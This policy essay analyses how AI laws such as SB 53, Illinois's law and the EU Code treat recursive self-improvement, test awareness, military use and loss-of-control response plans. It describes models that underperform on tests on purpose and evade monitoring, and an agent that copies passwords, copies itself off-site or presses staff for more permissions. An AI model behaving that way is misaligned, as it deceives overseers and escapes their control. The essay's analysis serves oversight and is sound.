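Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, gets little attention in the laws. SB 53's definitions and its list of subjects for a framework don't mention it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice and Lori Trahan's outline for a revised FRONTIER Act go further.

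If AI progress sped up as much as companies' own thresholds describe, more of it would happen between reports and reviews. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's threshold as roughly five times the 2024 rate of progress, sustained for several months. At that speed, a summary sent every three months would cover fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. Anthropic's new threshold is a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, according to Williams and Freund. SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks once a year, so two years' worth of progress could happen between reviews.

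Companies have also made some of these commitments vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration, but now refers only to "historical rates". Anthropic no longer promises that, when a model can do the work of a junior researcher, it will make a full case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

A legislator could argue that faster research isn't harmful in itself. Existing laws will apply to any dangerous model it produces if the model exceeds the compute threshold and officials have time to respond. A duty to report a sharp acceleration in research would give officials more time without banning anything.

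### Tests that a model may recognise

Most of these laws rely on developers' tests, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models deliberately did badly on tests to hide their abilities. It lists situational awareness, deception and deliberate underperformance as ways a model could evade monitoring.

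The EU's Code requires signatories to guard against models underperforming on tests. SB 53 requires a company to summarise its assessments and their results, but not to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Its rule on reporting deception might cover a model that hid its knowledge during a biology test, since the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. But the company would have to detect the concealment, and the concealment would have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

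Imperfect tests can still be useful. Huang and colleagues gave 13 leading models 29 short tests of their motives, harmful abilities and skill at evading monitoring. They multiplied the three results into a single score, on the theory that control is lost only when all three are present. They then ran 400 longer simulations and counted a failure whenever a model completed a harmful task without an automated monitor noticing. The scores correlated strongly with the models' average failure rates (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was weaker, at 0.57, for individual models in particular scenarios.

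GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their harmful abilities were similar. Compute thresholds can't detect such a difference, which is a good reason for laws to require tests of behaviour. But the study compared one set of artificial tests with another, so a model that recognised both could have misled the researchers in both. The sample of thirteen models was also small.

### Military and intelligence use

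SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and Illinois's law has the same exclusion. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use and began to seek defence work.

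Its report describes a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he didn't know how the company's system had been used, but said the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The deaths would probably not count under SB 53, whatever the system's role was. The exclusion would apply if the strike was lawful. Otherwise, the harm would still have to arise in one of the act's three listed ways, and a human decision to strike makes that unlikely.

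The exclusion is understandable because a state has little power over the country's armed forces, and public reports could help an enemy. A developer that supplies the Pentagon must still meet its other duties, such as describing how it protects the unreleased weights of its frontier models from theft. Congress could go further than the states by requiring confidential reports to its own committees.

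### What a response plan would contain

Stix and colleagues expect that society will eventually give some AI systems enough access and authority to cause a loss of control if anything goes wrong. They argue that governments should prepare for this with broad emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. Planning doesn't require a precise estimate, though, and much of what they recommend would also help with ordinary software failures.

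Much of the plan concerns the time before an emergency. For each important use of AI, an organisation would work out which connected systems could fail next. It would remove any tool the agent doesn't need and grant only the permissions the task requires. It would also have to prepare for an agent that tries to persuade staff to give it more permissions.

The missing responsibilities that Carlucci and colleagues found suggest what else a plan should cover. Suppose an agent with access to a company's code starts copying passwords at night. The plan should name an engineer who can cut off its access without first contacting the chief executive. It should tell the engineer how quickly to act, how to preserve the records, whom to call, and what to do if the agent has already copied itself to a machine that the company can't shut down.

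Some companies have parts of such a plan. Stelling and colleagues found that Nvidia promised regular safety drills, and that Anthropic had committed to develop procedures for pausing training and restricting access. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. But three of the act's four kinds of incident require actual harm, so a plan that covers only incidents that meet the legal definition could start too late. Incident reports go to California's emergency office, but the act doesn't require the office to prepare its own response plan.

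### Critics who think the laws have the wrong target

Other critics think catastrophic risk is too speculative to regulate. The AI company Cohere declined to cover models that act or copy themselves autonomously in its framework, saying that research on the danger was "limited in [its] methodological maturity and transparency". Carlucci and colleagues partly agree, saying that nobody can yet calculate a reliable probability of catastrophic loss of control, because it has never happened and researchers have no established way to break it down into measurable steps.

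Weak evidence is enough to justify requiring companies to publish documents and report incidents, since these duties cost large companies little and produce better evidence. It is a much weaker basis for a ban backed by prison sentences. Audit requirements fall somewhere between. According to Akerman, the technology trade group TechNet complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. The complaint is partly fair, but Illinois mainly requires auditors to check whether a company followed its own framework, which is less subjective than judging whether its model is safe.

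The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued during the 2024 debate over SB 1047 that talk of catastrophe distracts legislators from harm that AI is doing now. The Future of Life Institute, which takes the risk of extinction seriously, also reports a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves before they died by suicide. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides, SB 53 wouldn't treat them as a catastrophe, because the law requires more than 50 casualties from a single incident.

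Recent votes give the objection some support. Illinois's law on catastrophic risk passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to Akerman. Colorado repealed its rules on algorithmic discrimination before they took effect, after a lawsuit and years of political pressure. This doesn't show that one concern displaced the other, because Illinois's law required less of companies and Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law from the start.

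Legislators can also write rules that serve both purposes. Signatories to the EU's Code agree to report serious incidents in which their model led to even one death, so the same duty could cover both a suicide linked to a chatbot and a fatal accident caused by an agent that escaped control.
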